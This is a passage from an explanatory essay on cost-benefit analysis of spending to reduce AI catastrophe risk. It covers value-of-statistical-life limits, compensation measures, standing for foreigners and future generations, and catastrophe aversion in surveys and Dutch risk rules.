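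A premium for dreaded deaths could have a larger effect. People may pay more to avoid a slow death from cancer than a sudden one in a car, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used double the road-safety value for cancer deaths. Applying the same premium to AI would double the benefit of every safety measure, but the case for doing so is weak. People pay part of the cancer premium to avoid months of illness, and nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would kill slowly. People may also dislike the idea of dying through a technology they did not choose and cannot control, but survey respondents may report a high willingness to pay only because they think the event is likely. In that case, an analyst who adds a premium based on their answers and then multiplies by the probability of a catastrophe counts the probability twice. Combining a dread premium with extra weight for simultaneous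 deaths also risks double counting.

The safety commission also worried that doubling the VSL for children made it appear to be inflating benefits to get the result it wanted. An agency that used a higher VSL for AI risk would face the same complaint. The ordinary figure is easier to defend, and benefits exceed costs in the cautious calculation even without a premium.

### Where multiplication stops working

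The VSL measures how much people will pay per unit of risk reduction when the risk is very small, and an analyst who multiplies it by a large risk assumes that this rate stays the same. At a 10% risk the assumption clearly fails, because a VSL of $10 million implies that each person would pay $1 million to remove the risk, and few people have that much. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that even a 1% risk implies a payment of $100,000, which is more than the yearly gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000.

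To see how far the slope bends, one needs a utility function, a formula that converts what people consume into how well off they are. Jones uses one in which each extra dollar adds less than the dollar before:

u(c) = ū − 1/c

Here *c* is consumption and ū is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive. Jones sets ū so that the rest of an average American's life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000.

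Suppose that such a person faces a probability *p* of dying in a catastrophe at the end of the next ten years, and can pay to remove it by consuming less during those years. Their budget *B* for the decade is $560,000. Write *V* for the $10 million and *m* for the most they would pay. With this function, an extra dollar adds 1/B² to utility, so survival adds V/B². The person pays until the utility they give up equals the expected utility they save:

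1/(B − m) − 1/B = pV/B²

Solving for *m* gives

m = pV ÷ (1 + pV/B)

The numerator, pV, is the ordinary linear rule. The denominator corrects it because money becomes more valuable to a person as they give up more of it. The same formula works for other budgets, such as one year's consumption ($56,000) or 40 years' consumption ($2.24 million).

| Risk removed | Linear rule | Paying from 40 years' consumption | Paying from ten years' consumption | Paying from one year's consumption |
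|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $998 | $982 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,700 | $84,800 | $35,900 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $691,000 | $359,000 | $53,000 |

In this model, the linear rule overstates willingness to pay by a percentage equal to its estimate's share of the budget. At a 1% risk, the estimate is $100,000, which is 18% of a ten-year budget and therefore 18% too high. The estimate is 10% too high at a risk of about 0.56%, and twice the correct amount at 5.6%. For someone who has to pay within a year, it is already twice the correct amount at a risk of 0.56%.

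The 10-year column suits a threat to the whole population better than the 40-year column. A single person who learns of a large risk can borrow against future earnings or sell a house to pay for reducing it. If everyone tries this at once, hardly anyone is left to lend or buy, and the country has to pay mostly from what it produces while the danger lasts.

These figures depend on the utility function. With a logarithmic function, in which the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly, the person would pay $466,000 from the ten-year budget to remove a 10% risk, rather than $359,000. Both amounts are far below the linear rule's $1 million, and no sensible utility function would give that figure, because nobody can pay more than they have.

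The same reasoning explains why valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, which is well over 100 times annual GDP and more than the country could ever pay. In the example above, a person certain to die at the end of the decade would give up about $530,000 to prevent it. Across the population, that comes to $180 trillion, or about a nineteenth of the $3.4 quadrillion. The larger figure is still useful for converting small changes in risk into dollars, because it implies $10 per person for a one-in-a-million reduction, which people could easily pay.

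The linear rule's error depends on how much of the risk a safety programme removes. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, the programme lowers each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points, which is worth about $3,850 at a VSL of $7 million. That is 0.7% of the ten-year budget, so the linear rule is 0.7% too high. Their preferred estimate is about $33,000 per person before discounting, which makes the error about 6%. The objection therefore does not overturn their result, although it would overturn the same calculation for a proposal to remove a 10% risk entirely.

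Removing a small part of a large risk can be worth slightly more than the standard VSL suggests, because a person who may soon die has less reason to hold on to money. Economists call this the "dead-anyway" effect. If money has no value to a person after death, someone facing a 10% risk of dying will pay about 11% more for the same small reduction in risk than someone facing almost no risk. At a 1% risk, the increase is about 1%.

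### Being paid to accept the risk

An analyst could instead ask how much compensation a person would demand to accept a danger, not how much they would pay to remove it. The difference matters for AI because developers create the risk through what they choose to build. If people have a right not to be exposed to that risk, the natural measure of their loss is the payment they would require to accept it, rather than what they could afford to pay to avoid it.

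Using the same utility function, the required compensation is

pV ÷ (1 − pV/B)

The only change is the minus sign. For a 0.01% risk, the person would demand $1,002 and pay $998, so the choice of measure hardly matters. For a 1% risk, they would demand about $122,000 and pay about $85,000. As the risk approaches 5.6%, the denominator approaches zero and the compensation grows without limit, so no sum is enough for a 10% risk.

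In this model, no payment can make up for a large enough risk of death, because utility has a ceiling. However much someone consumes in a decade, their well-being during those years never rises above a fixed level, and even reaching that level would not make up for a large chance of losing everything afterwards. If utility has no ceiling, some payment is always enough. With the logarithmic function, for example, the person would accept a 10% risk for about $2.8 million. It is hard to know which function is right, because nobody has observed people accepting a one-in-ten chance of death in exchange for millions of dollars.

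A cost-benefit test based on the compensation people would require to accept a risk could forbid a risky AI project outright, while a test based on their willingness to pay to avoid the risk would assign a finite loss to the same danger. The usual VSL cannot show which test to use, because it is estimated from risks so small that both measures give nearly the same answer. An analyst who uses either the linear rule or willingness to pay to value a government's decision to permit a 10% risk has assumed that the public must pay the developers for its safety.

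### Broome's objection

John Broome, an economist and philosopher, argued in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978) that the whole method depends on not knowing who will die. Suppose a government plans a project that will kill one person in a town of 100,000. If nobody knows who the victim will be, each resident faces a 1-in-100,000 risk and might accept $100 for it, so the project passes if its other benefits exceed $10 million. If the government learns the victim's name, that person would probably refuse any sum, so the people who gain from the project could not compensate them and the project would fail. One person dies either way, and Broome saw no reason why the death should be acceptable merely because nobody knows whose it will be.

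Knowing who would die also changes the value of saving a life. The victim can offer only what he or she owns, which may be far less than $10 million, and the other residents are no longer paying for their own safety. They may still give generously, as strangers do for the six-year-old girl in Schelling's example, but the VSL does not measure that generosity.

James Buchanan and Roger Faith, and separately Michael Jones-Lee, answered Broome in 1979. They argued that people have to choose with the information they have. A driver who accepts a small risk for a quicker journey has not made a mistake just because someone who knew about the coming crash would have stayed at home. If a policy gives everyone a gamble that each of them would accept, finding out later who lost does not show that offering the gamble was unfair.

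This reply is convincing when the people who face the risk also receive the benefit. It is weaker when a government imposes the risk on people who get little in return or never agreed to it. Broome's argument also creates a practical problem. Almost any large road or building project will kill someone, so a government that treated each such death as an infinite loss would have to build nothing or decide by some other method. The RAND bomber study shows the danger of using a method that leaves lives unpriced.

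Broome's complaint is that pricing road deaths relies on ignorance of who will die, even though the government can be nearly sure that somebody will. With an extinction risk, everyone knows who the victims would be, and the uncertainty is about whether the event will happen. If an official approved an AI project with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the most likely outcome would be that nobody died. The complaint therefore has less force against pricing a small risk of extinction than against pricing road deaths. It regains some force for a catastrophe that kills five billion people and spares the rest, since the survivors might have gained from the technology and could never compensate the dead.

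## Whether foreigners and future people count

Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion figure covers only American deaths, yet Americans would make up only about 4% of the dead in a catastrophe that struck every country equally. The calculation excludes gains and losses to the other 96%, and to the people who would be born in later centuries if humanity survived, so neither group has "standing". Giving foreigners standing can multiply the benefit by four or by 24, depending on how the analyst values their lives, and including distant generations can multiply it by tens of thousands.

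### American guidance on effects abroad

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and to report effects outside the country separately. An agency that follows it counts American lives in its main table and can list foreign lives in another.

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) kept Americans as the usual focus. But agencies could include effects on foreigners in the main analysis if those effects were a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate, if a legal obligation supported a global count, or if counting the harm to everyone might induce other countries to regulate it too. The last reason fits AI well, because a system built in one country could kill people in every country. An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count their costs as well. For an AI rule, these would include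 the losses of foreign users who wait longer for a useful product.

The 2003 text is in force again, restored by a January 2025 order (The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*, 2025). In that order, the White House (2025) also told OMB to revoke every appendix and guideline that accompanied the 2023 version. But the 2003 text has less influence than it once did. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) point out in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has told agencies to repeal existing rules that no statute requires, whatever their benefits and costs.

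The choice between the two texts matters less than it seems, because either one lets an administration count foreigners or leave them out. The 2003 circular was in force in 2021, when OMB and other agencies recommended using global estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases. OMB later explained that the available models could not reasonably separate out the American share, and that a global figure might encourage other countries to cut their own emissions. Shulman and Thornley cite this practice as a precedent for counting the foreign lives that preventing catastrophes would save. An administration could make the same case for AI under the 2003 text. The 2023 text left the choice to the agency, so an administration that did not want to count foreigners could have ignored them.

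An analysis that counts only benefits to Americans should still include some of what happens abroad. Suppose that an American testing rule lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, and that other governments copy it and lower the probability by another two in a million. Americans benefit from the full reduction of three in a million, which is worth $10.2 billion at $10 million per life. In 2023 OMB listed this kind of reciprocity among the effects on Americans, and an agency has the same reason to count it under the 2003 text. It would be hard, though, to show that other governments would follow.

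### Carrying a value across borders

An analyst who gives foreigners standing needs a VSL for each country, and many countries have few studies of their own. The usual solution is to start from a country with many studies and adjust for income:

VSL abroad = US VSL × (income abroad ÷ US income)^*e*

Here *e* is the income elasticity, which HHS sets at one when it raises the American VSL over time. If *e* is one and American income is $85,000 a head, a VSL of $10 million becomes $1 million in a country with an income of $8,500 a head, and $294,000 in a country with an income of $2,500. Some analysts prefer a higher elasticity for poor countries, where households need nearly all their income for food and shelter. If *e* is 1.5, the VSL in the poorer country falls to about $50,000.

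British figures give reason for caution about such adjustments. Starting from a VSL of $10 million, the formula predicts a British VSL of roughly $6 million, about twice the roughly $3 million that British officials use. If the method is off by a factor of two between two rich countries with plenty of data, its results for the poorest countries are rough guesses.

World income is roughly $13,500 per person at market exchange rates, so with an income elasticity of one, the average VSL worldwide is about $1.6 million. Reducing everyone's risk of death by one in a million saves 340 statistical lives in the United States and about 8,200 worldwide.

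| Who has standing | Statistical lives saved | Average VSL | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 340 | $10 million | $3.4 billion |
| Everyone, with VSLs in proportion to income | 8,200 | $1.6 million | $13 billion |
| Everyone, at the American VSL | 8,200 | $10 million | $82 billion |

The $13 billion figure depends on how the analyst compares incomes. A dollar buys more in poor countries, so adjusting for local prices raises average world income to about $24,000 and the value of the cut in risk to about $23 billion.

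Many people find the income adjustment repugnant, since it values an American life at 34 times the life of someone in a country with an income of $2,500 a head. When economists did something similar for a United Nations climate report in the 1990s, governments of developing countries objected. The usual defence is that a VSL describes what people would give up for safety. Paying $10 for a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of death would take about 0.01% of an average American's yearly income, but 0.4% of the income of someone who earns $2,500. A government that made the poorer person pay $10 would probably leave them worse off, because they have more urgent uses for the money. This defence is sound when people pay for their own protection, but when a richer country pays, the lower value reflects only the poorer person's poverty, which no longer limits what can be spent.

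The alternative is a single value for everyone. Using the American figure raises the world total to $82 billion. Using the world average of $1.6 million keeps the total at $13 billion but reduces the American part from $3.4 billion to $540 million. So for a hazard that threatens everyone equally, a single value at the world average gives the same total as values proportional to income. Preventing extinction protects every country, so assigning a lower value to poorer people's lives does not direct protection away from them. It could do so for a hazard that strikes unevenly, such as a pathogen designed with AI that kills mostly where hospitals are scarce.

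Analysts can also keep the income adjustment and give extra weight to each dollar that goes to a poorer person. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2023) reports that OMB's 2023 text allowed agencies to do this for the groups a rule affects, with an elasticity of 1.4. A dollar then counts about 25 times as much (10 to the power of 1.4) for someone with a tenth of the reference income. If an analyst applied this formula across borders, the $1 million VSL of a person with a tenth of the average American income would become $25 million, or two and a half times the American figure. The same weights would apply to costs, so a safety rule that kept people in poor countries from getting cheap medical advice would look very expensive.

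### Who pays for a benefit that everyone shares

A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good, because protecting one person takes nothing away from another and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. OMB notes that such goods may be underprovided because their benefits are spread over many people while the costs often fall on a few. If VSLs are proportional to income, the United States receives about 26% of the world's benefit. If it pays alone and counts only its own citizens, it will reject any measure whose value to the world is less than about four times the cost. A country with 2% of world income would reject any measure worth less to the world than 50 times the cost.

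On the cautious inputs, the $10 billion AI programme passes the cost-benefit test for the United States if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 65,000. A country with a tenth of America's national income would need a reduction of 1 in 6,500 to justify the same programme, while all countries together would need only 1 in 250,000. Each government also has a reason to wait, because it gets the same protection if someone else pays, and actual budgets show signs of this free-riding.

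Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Using cautious assumptions, they value this reduction at $646 billion for Americans, so the measure fails a cost-benefit test for the United States alone. They argue that it would pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

They do not say how large the coalition has to be, but a rough calculation suggests that the United States and the European Union could be enough. The EU has about 450 million people, with incomes around half the American level. At half the American VSL, the same cut is worth about $440 billion to them, which brings the joint benefit to $1.09 trillion, just above the $1 trillion cost. They could not split the cost equally, because the Europeans would pay $500 billion for a benefit of $440 billion. The American share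 would have to be between $560 billion and $646 billion. If European governments think the measure would work only half as well as Americans expect, they would value it at $220 billion, and no split would work because the joint benefit would be less than the cost.

The example also depends on the cautious inputs. With the paper's preferred VSL and discount rate, a cut of 0.1 points is worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans, and the United States should fund the measure even if no other country contributes. The incentive problem would then arise only for more expensive measures.

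### Future generations

The calculation already includes some future people. About a fifth of the $646 billion, or $129 billion, is for years of life that would go to Americans born during the decade. People who will exist only if humanity survives are a harder case. In a footnote to its 2023 circular, OMB allowed an agency assessing a rule that might prevent a catastrophe to consider the long-run effects on future generations "who would be affected". That wording covers people who would grow up after a catastrophe, but it is much less clear that it covers people who would never be born because of one.

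Counting future people can affect the result more than any other choice in the analysis. Jones's estimate of justified spending rises when he adds a single future generation, and a longer future has a far larger effect. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives, and lowering its probability by one in a million would save 100 million of them in expectation. At the world-average VSL, with no discounting, those lives are worth about $160 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

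Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments cannot use reasoning of this kind. They direct their objection at the best-known argument for longtermism, the view that making humanity's long-term future go well deserves particular concern. Their case has these steps:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Their lives will be good on average.
3. Other things being equal, it is better if the future contains more good lives.
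4. If all this is true, the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and it is worth reducing the risk of that loss even at extreme cost to people now alive.
5. Governments could actually impose such costs, because there are expensive measures that would lower the risk a little further.
6. Most people care about future generations only to a limited extent, so a government that imposed these costs would lose their support.
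7. A democratic government therefore cannot base its policy on the argument.

The paper supports the fifth step with examples. A government could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild it. It could raise the money by taxing consumption and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. The sixth step is a prediction about voters. It is plausible because few governments would stay in power after cutting pensions to fund underground colonies.

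The fourth step is more open to challenge. In published comments on the paper, Ord objected that someone can accept that extinction would be an overwhelming loss and still deny that a government may impose sacrifices of any size to prevent it. People who believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace do not usually conclude that a state may demand vast sacrifices from its citizens for foreigners. Ord argued that a person can likewise believe that everyone matters equally regardless of when they live and still accept limits on what the state may force the living to give up. He added that some reasons to dread extinction do not depend on the number of future people, such as the thought of breaking a chain of some 10,000 generations.

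Ord also doubted that longtermists' actual proposals are too demanding. He had suggested raising the world's spending on existential risks from less than 0.001% of its output to about a hundred times that level, with 1% as a possible long-term target. He thought his proposal was not very different from a $400 billion US package, which he put at 2% of a year's GDP.

Thornley replied that the paper was aimed at the argument from the enormous number of future people, and agreed that other longtermist arguments do not demand too much. But he said they do not help a government decide when to stop spending, because they include no threshold for how much a measure must lower the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. He also noted that the $400 billion covers ten years. On Ord's figure, that is about 0.2% of GDP a year, a fifth of the 1% target.

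Thornley is right that a share of GDP does not by itself show whether any particular measure is worth funding. But a government with a fixed budget can rank measures by how much they lower the risk per dollar and fund them in order until the money runs out. The last measure funded then sets the minimum risk reduction per dollar. Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of basing that minimum on evidence about what people pay for safety, whereas someone has to choose the 1% figure. Both approaches need the same estimates of how much each measure lowers the risk.

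Counting future people would also change which hazards get funded. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, because humanity would probably recover. He puts the existential risk from AI at 10%. On these figures, AI is about twice as serious as nuclear war if only present people count, and a hundred times as serious if the long-term future is what matters. Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist government with the same budget would probably move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics.

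### What citizens would pay for posterity

Shulman and Thornley propose instead counting what citizens would pay to help future generations, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. They take the idea from the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued that people lose something when governments act against their moral commitments, and that analysts should measure the loss by what people would pay to prevent it. Future people still have no standing under this approach and benefit only as far as living citizens care about them.

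American officials and courts have used similar reasoning. When the Department of Justice wrote rules on access for disabled people in 2010, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs even if people who do not use wheelchairs were each willing to pay only pennies for accessible buildings. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected the Interior Department's way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they never expect to visit.

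The money would go to things that do little for people alive today, above all refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. If each of 330 million Americans would pay $5 a year, the government could spend up to

330 million × $5 = $1.65 billion a year

Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to fund extensive refuges. They also argue that spending more would reduce existential risk only slightly, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already have funded the most effective measures.

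Economists' standard objection to counting altruism is that people who value others' safety should also regret what others pay for it. If a rule makes your neighbour safer but raises her taxes, and the benefit to her equals the cost, your concern for her adds nothing to the total. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations will not have to pay for what the present one buys for them, so there is no cost to cancel the benefit. That is true if the government raises the money through taxes now, but if it borrows, later taxpayers bear part of the cost and some of the objection returns.

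Another objection is that people who care about posterity can give to charity. But many would contribute only if they knew that others would too, and a tax can guarantee that.

The argument is weak because the $5 figure is illustrative rather than measured. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills most people but not all. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. These answers show that the argument can persuade many people, but none of the respondents had to pay anything. Opinions that shift so much with the wording are also a poor basis for a budget. The reported willingness to pay could just as easily be 50 cents or $50, and the justified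 spending would change in proportion.

The same method could give foreigners a small place in a domestic analysis. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect people abroad, that protection would also be worth $1.65 billion a year. The problem of cancelling costs is more serious here, because foreigners may well bear some of the costs of an American AI rule.

### The charity that saves a life for $5,000

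GiveWell, which evaluates charities, recommends some that save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. A government that values a statistical life at $10 million is willing to spend up to 2,000 times as much to save one. Critics of calculations like Jones's ask why anyone should fund uncertain work on AI when the same money could save far more lives with near-certainty.

The factor of 2,000 compares the charities' cost per life saved with the VSL, which is the most a government should pay for each statistical life. A programme against a global catastrophe may cost much less than the VSL per life once foreigners count. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would save five million lives worldwide in expectation if it cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $80,000 each. With a cut of 0.5 points, their preferred estimate, the cost would be $16,000. The $10 billion AI programme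 would match the charities if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.04 points, about a twenty-fifth of the risk from AI over the decade on Ord's figures. These costs are before discounting, which would make the comparison less favourable to the AI programme.

For a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive, the charities are therefore a better use of money than the whole package, and the AI programme is better than the charities only if it is quite effective. However, the charities could not keep saving lives at the same cost with unlimited funding. At $5,000 a life, $400 billion would have to save 80 million people. About five million children under five die each year, so preventing all of those deaths for a decade would save only about 50 million.

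A national government that counts only its own citizens gets a different answer, because the people the charities save have no standing in its analysis and saving them adds almost no benefit. The comparison with these charities would also count against an American road-safety rule that costs $5 million per life saved, which the Department of Transportation would readily approve. A measure passes the domestic test if its benefits to citizens exceed its costs, but the money might still do far more good elsewhere in the world. A government that gave foreigners full standing to strengthen the case for AI safety would have to compare it with foreign aid such as malaria nets, in addition to domestic safety measures such as guard rails.

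## Whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out

Suppose a government has the money to remove one of two hazards. A failing bridge is certain to kill one person this year. A chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and otherwise harms nobody. Each hazard causes one expected death, so at a VSL of $10 million, removing either one is worth $10 million. If 1,000 deaths together are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, this calculation undervalues protection against an AI catastrophe.

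A person who would rather deal with the plant is averse to catastrophe. Analysts often describe this attitude with a power of the death toll:

harm = N^a

Here N is the number of people who die together, and the formula expresses the harm as a number of single deaths. If *a* is one, the harm equals N. If *a* is above one, each death counts for more when others die at the same time, and the weight per death, N^(a−1), is the catastrophe premium. With *a* = 1.2, 1,000 simultaneous deaths are as bad as about 4,000 separate ones, so the plant is about four times as bad as the bridge. A billion simultaneous deaths are as bad as 63 billion separate ones, or nearly eight times the number of people alive.

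*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses a broader definition that needs no exponent. It compares hazards with the same expected number of deaths and calls one more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out. People are catastrophe averse if they prefer the narrower spread and catastrophe accepting if they prefer the wider one.

A small change in the exponent can determine whether spending to prevent an AI catastrophe passes a cost-benefit test. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, a global catastrophe kills at least 183 million Americans. The table applies three exponents to that death toll. The lowest comes from a survey about road accidents.

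| Exponent | Weight per death | Value of the $400 billion package | Cut in risk that justifies the $10 billion AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.05 | $31 billion | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1 | 1 | $646 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1.2 | 45 | $29 trillion | 1 in 2.9 million |

The package cuts each American's risk of dying by about 1 in 1,800. It is worth $88,000 per person at an exponent of 1.2 and about $2,000 without the premium. Each person's own risk is the same in both cases, so nobody would pay the extra $86,000 for their own safety, and the premium needs some other justification.

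The formula also gives odd results because the weight of each death depends on how many people the analysis counts. If AI killed everyone, each death would have a weight of 96 in a worldwide analysis, 51 in an American one and 13 in one for a country with 400,000 people.

### Keeney's theorem

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that anyone who judges hazards by the number of deaths, and who thinks it fairer to share risk equally, must be "catastrophe accepting". Such a person prefers a small chance of many deaths to a larger chance of fewer deaths when the expected number of deaths is the same.

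Two people are enough to show why. Suppose one of them faces a 20% risk of death and the other faces none, and a policy could give each a 10% risk instead. If the risks are independent, the probabilities are:

| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both rows. Sharing the risk makes it more likely that nobody dies and also more likely that both do. In general, if the two risks are *p* and *q*, the probability that both people die is *pq*. For a fixed total risk, *pq* is largest when the two risks are equal. Someone who prefers the equal split therefore prefers the wider spread of death tolls.

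The proof assumes that one person's death makes another's no more likely, which is false for most real catastrophes. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, by Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, extends the theorem to dependent risks. Correlation can change the spread of death tolls without changing how fairly the risk is shared. Suppose two people each face a 10% risk of death. There is a 10% chance of two deaths if they can only die together, and a 20% chance of one death if they can never die together, but the risk is shared equally in both cases. An AI system that could kill everyone already exposes people to roughly equal risks, so a government can be averse to that catastrophe without being unfair to anyone.

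### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Keeney later worked with Robert Winkler on *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), which separates the fairness of people's chances from the fairness of what happens to them. An example from the economist Peter Diamond compares three situations, each with two people and one expected death. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both live or both die. In the second, it decides which one dies, and in the third, one named person is certain to die. Naming the victim in advance makes the chances unfair, while choosing the victim by coin toss makes the chances fair but the outcome unequal. Chances and outcomes are both equal only when the two people live or die together, which is also the most catastrophic case.

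Rheinberger and Treich compare several rules that economists have proposed for ranking such cases. A planner who adds up everyone's expected well-being is indifferent between all three. A rule that gives extra weight to people with poor prospects ranks the case of the named victim below the other two, which it ranks equally. A rule by Marc Fleurbaey that values equal outcomes favours the shared fate. Peter Fishburn and Rakesh Sarin's earlier definition of fairness of outcomes is nearly the same as Rheinberger and Treich's definition of a catastrophic spread, so an outcome that is fairer by the first definition is usually more catastrophic by the second.

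Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber designed a rule that can be averse to catastrophe. For two people it is

welfare = [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)] ÷ ε

where *u* is one for a person who lives and zero for a person who dies. If ε is 0.2, welfare is 1.8 when both live, 1 when one lives and 0 when neither does. The first death costs 0.8 and the last costs 1. The shared fate therefore has an average welfare of 0.9, and the cases with exactly one death have a welfare of 1. A negative ε would reverse the ranking.

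A related rule treats society as averse to risks to its total well-being over time. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015), in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, compared a model using this rule with the standard model of climate policy. In their climate example, switching to the rule affected policy about as much as multiplying the probability of collapse by 100.

Some rules rank a coin toss that kills either both of two people or neither differently from one that kills exactly one of them. A serious objection is that each person has a 50% chance of dying either way. If they care only about their own survival, neither would pay to replace one toss with the other. A planner who taxes them to replace the first with the second therefore makes both worse off by their own judgement. This is awkward for cost-benefit analysis, which bases its values on what people would pay.

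The objection no longer holds when people care what happens to others. Schelling suggested that a family of four who must fly, and who know that one of four aircraft is defective, should all take the same plane. Each member's risk is the same either way, but flying together makes it very unlikely that any of them will have to mourn the others. By contrast, the American president and vice-president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. In both cases, whether deaths are worse together depends on how they affect the people left behind.

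### What people choose in surveys

Most survey respondents do not want governments to pay extra to avoid large accidents. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. For example, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said yes, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

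Small changes in the question can change people's answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

An experiment also gave the opposite result when other researchers repeated it. For *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1-in-100 risk of death for each person in the group. The shared risk has a 26% chance of killing two or more people. Of the 118 people asked, 100 preferred the certain death. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 other people the same question,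 42 preferred the shared risk.

Fairness explains part of the acceptance. Keller and Sarin also described an island with too little serum to protect 100 people fully. A health officer could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses, and people almost always preferred the option they called fairer. Equal doses produce the wider spread of death tolls, but probably no one chose them for that reason. These answers have little bearing on an AI catastrophe that threatens everyone alike.

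People also become less sensitive as the numbers rise. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that respondents cared less about saving a given number of lives when more people were at risk, an effect the researchers called psychophysical numbing. In one of his own surveys, on road accidents, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths. With that exponent, a billion deaths at once are as bad as 36 million separate ones. An official would probably struggle to defend this to the public, since it means that a victim's death matters less because others die too. The VSL at least comes from decisions people make about their own safety, whereas hardly anyone has experience of choosing between death tolls for a whole society.

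How much people will pay to prevent deaths also depends on the hazard. In a survey by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues, people were willing to pay more to avoid nuclear disasters than the expected number of deaths would justify. An AI catastrophe is more like a nuclear accident than a car crash, because it is unfamiliar and ordinary people cannot control it. But respondents paid attention to the size of the nuclear accident and neglected its probability. If people do the same with AI, analysts can learn little from their answers about how they would weigh a tiny risk of an enormous loss.

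Surveys about deaths are always hypothetical, and most of those in the review involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. In an experiment with real money, Andreas Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might strike them alone than against one that would strike everyone together. They apparently minded a loss less when others shared it. This also does not support valuing deaths more highly when they happen at once, though people's reactions to losing money in a laboratory are a poor guide to how they feel about mass death.

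### Legal limits on group risk

Some regulators have assumed that the public is more averse to catastrophe than these surveys suggest. The Netherlands uses the following guideline for each chemical plant or similar site:

yearly probability of N or more deaths ≤ 1 ÷ (1,000 × N²)

The guideline allows an accident that kills at least ten people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 people once in ten million years. When the death toll rises tenfold, the allowed probability falls a hundredfold. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, authorities may approve a site that exceeds these limits if they justify the decision.

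For a billion deaths, the line allows a probability of one in 10²¹ a year, or once in about 70 billion times the age of the universe. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, spread over a century, is about one in 1,000 a year. Even if the true risk were a billion times lower, it would still be a billion times higher than the line allows. No test could show that a system meets this standard, because the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far greater than the risk the standard allows. The guideline would count against any AI system that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, whatever its benefits.

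If the value of preventing deaths also rises with the square of their number, nearly any expense seems worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth about $120 quintillion, a million times what the world produces in a year. The rule may work reasonably well for accidents that kill ten or 100 people, but nobody designed it for disasters that kill a billion.

Another Dutch formula, proposed for flood protection, adds three times the standard deviation of the yearly death toll to the expected number of deaths. For an event with a yearly probability of one in 1,000, the formula multiplies the expected deaths by about 96. At one in a million, it multiplies them by about 3,000. The multiplier is therefore largest for the rarest events, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

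Dutch practice is inconsistent. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of the country's safety policies, points out that cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count deaths in proportion to their number, even though a flood can kill more people than an accident at a chemical plant.

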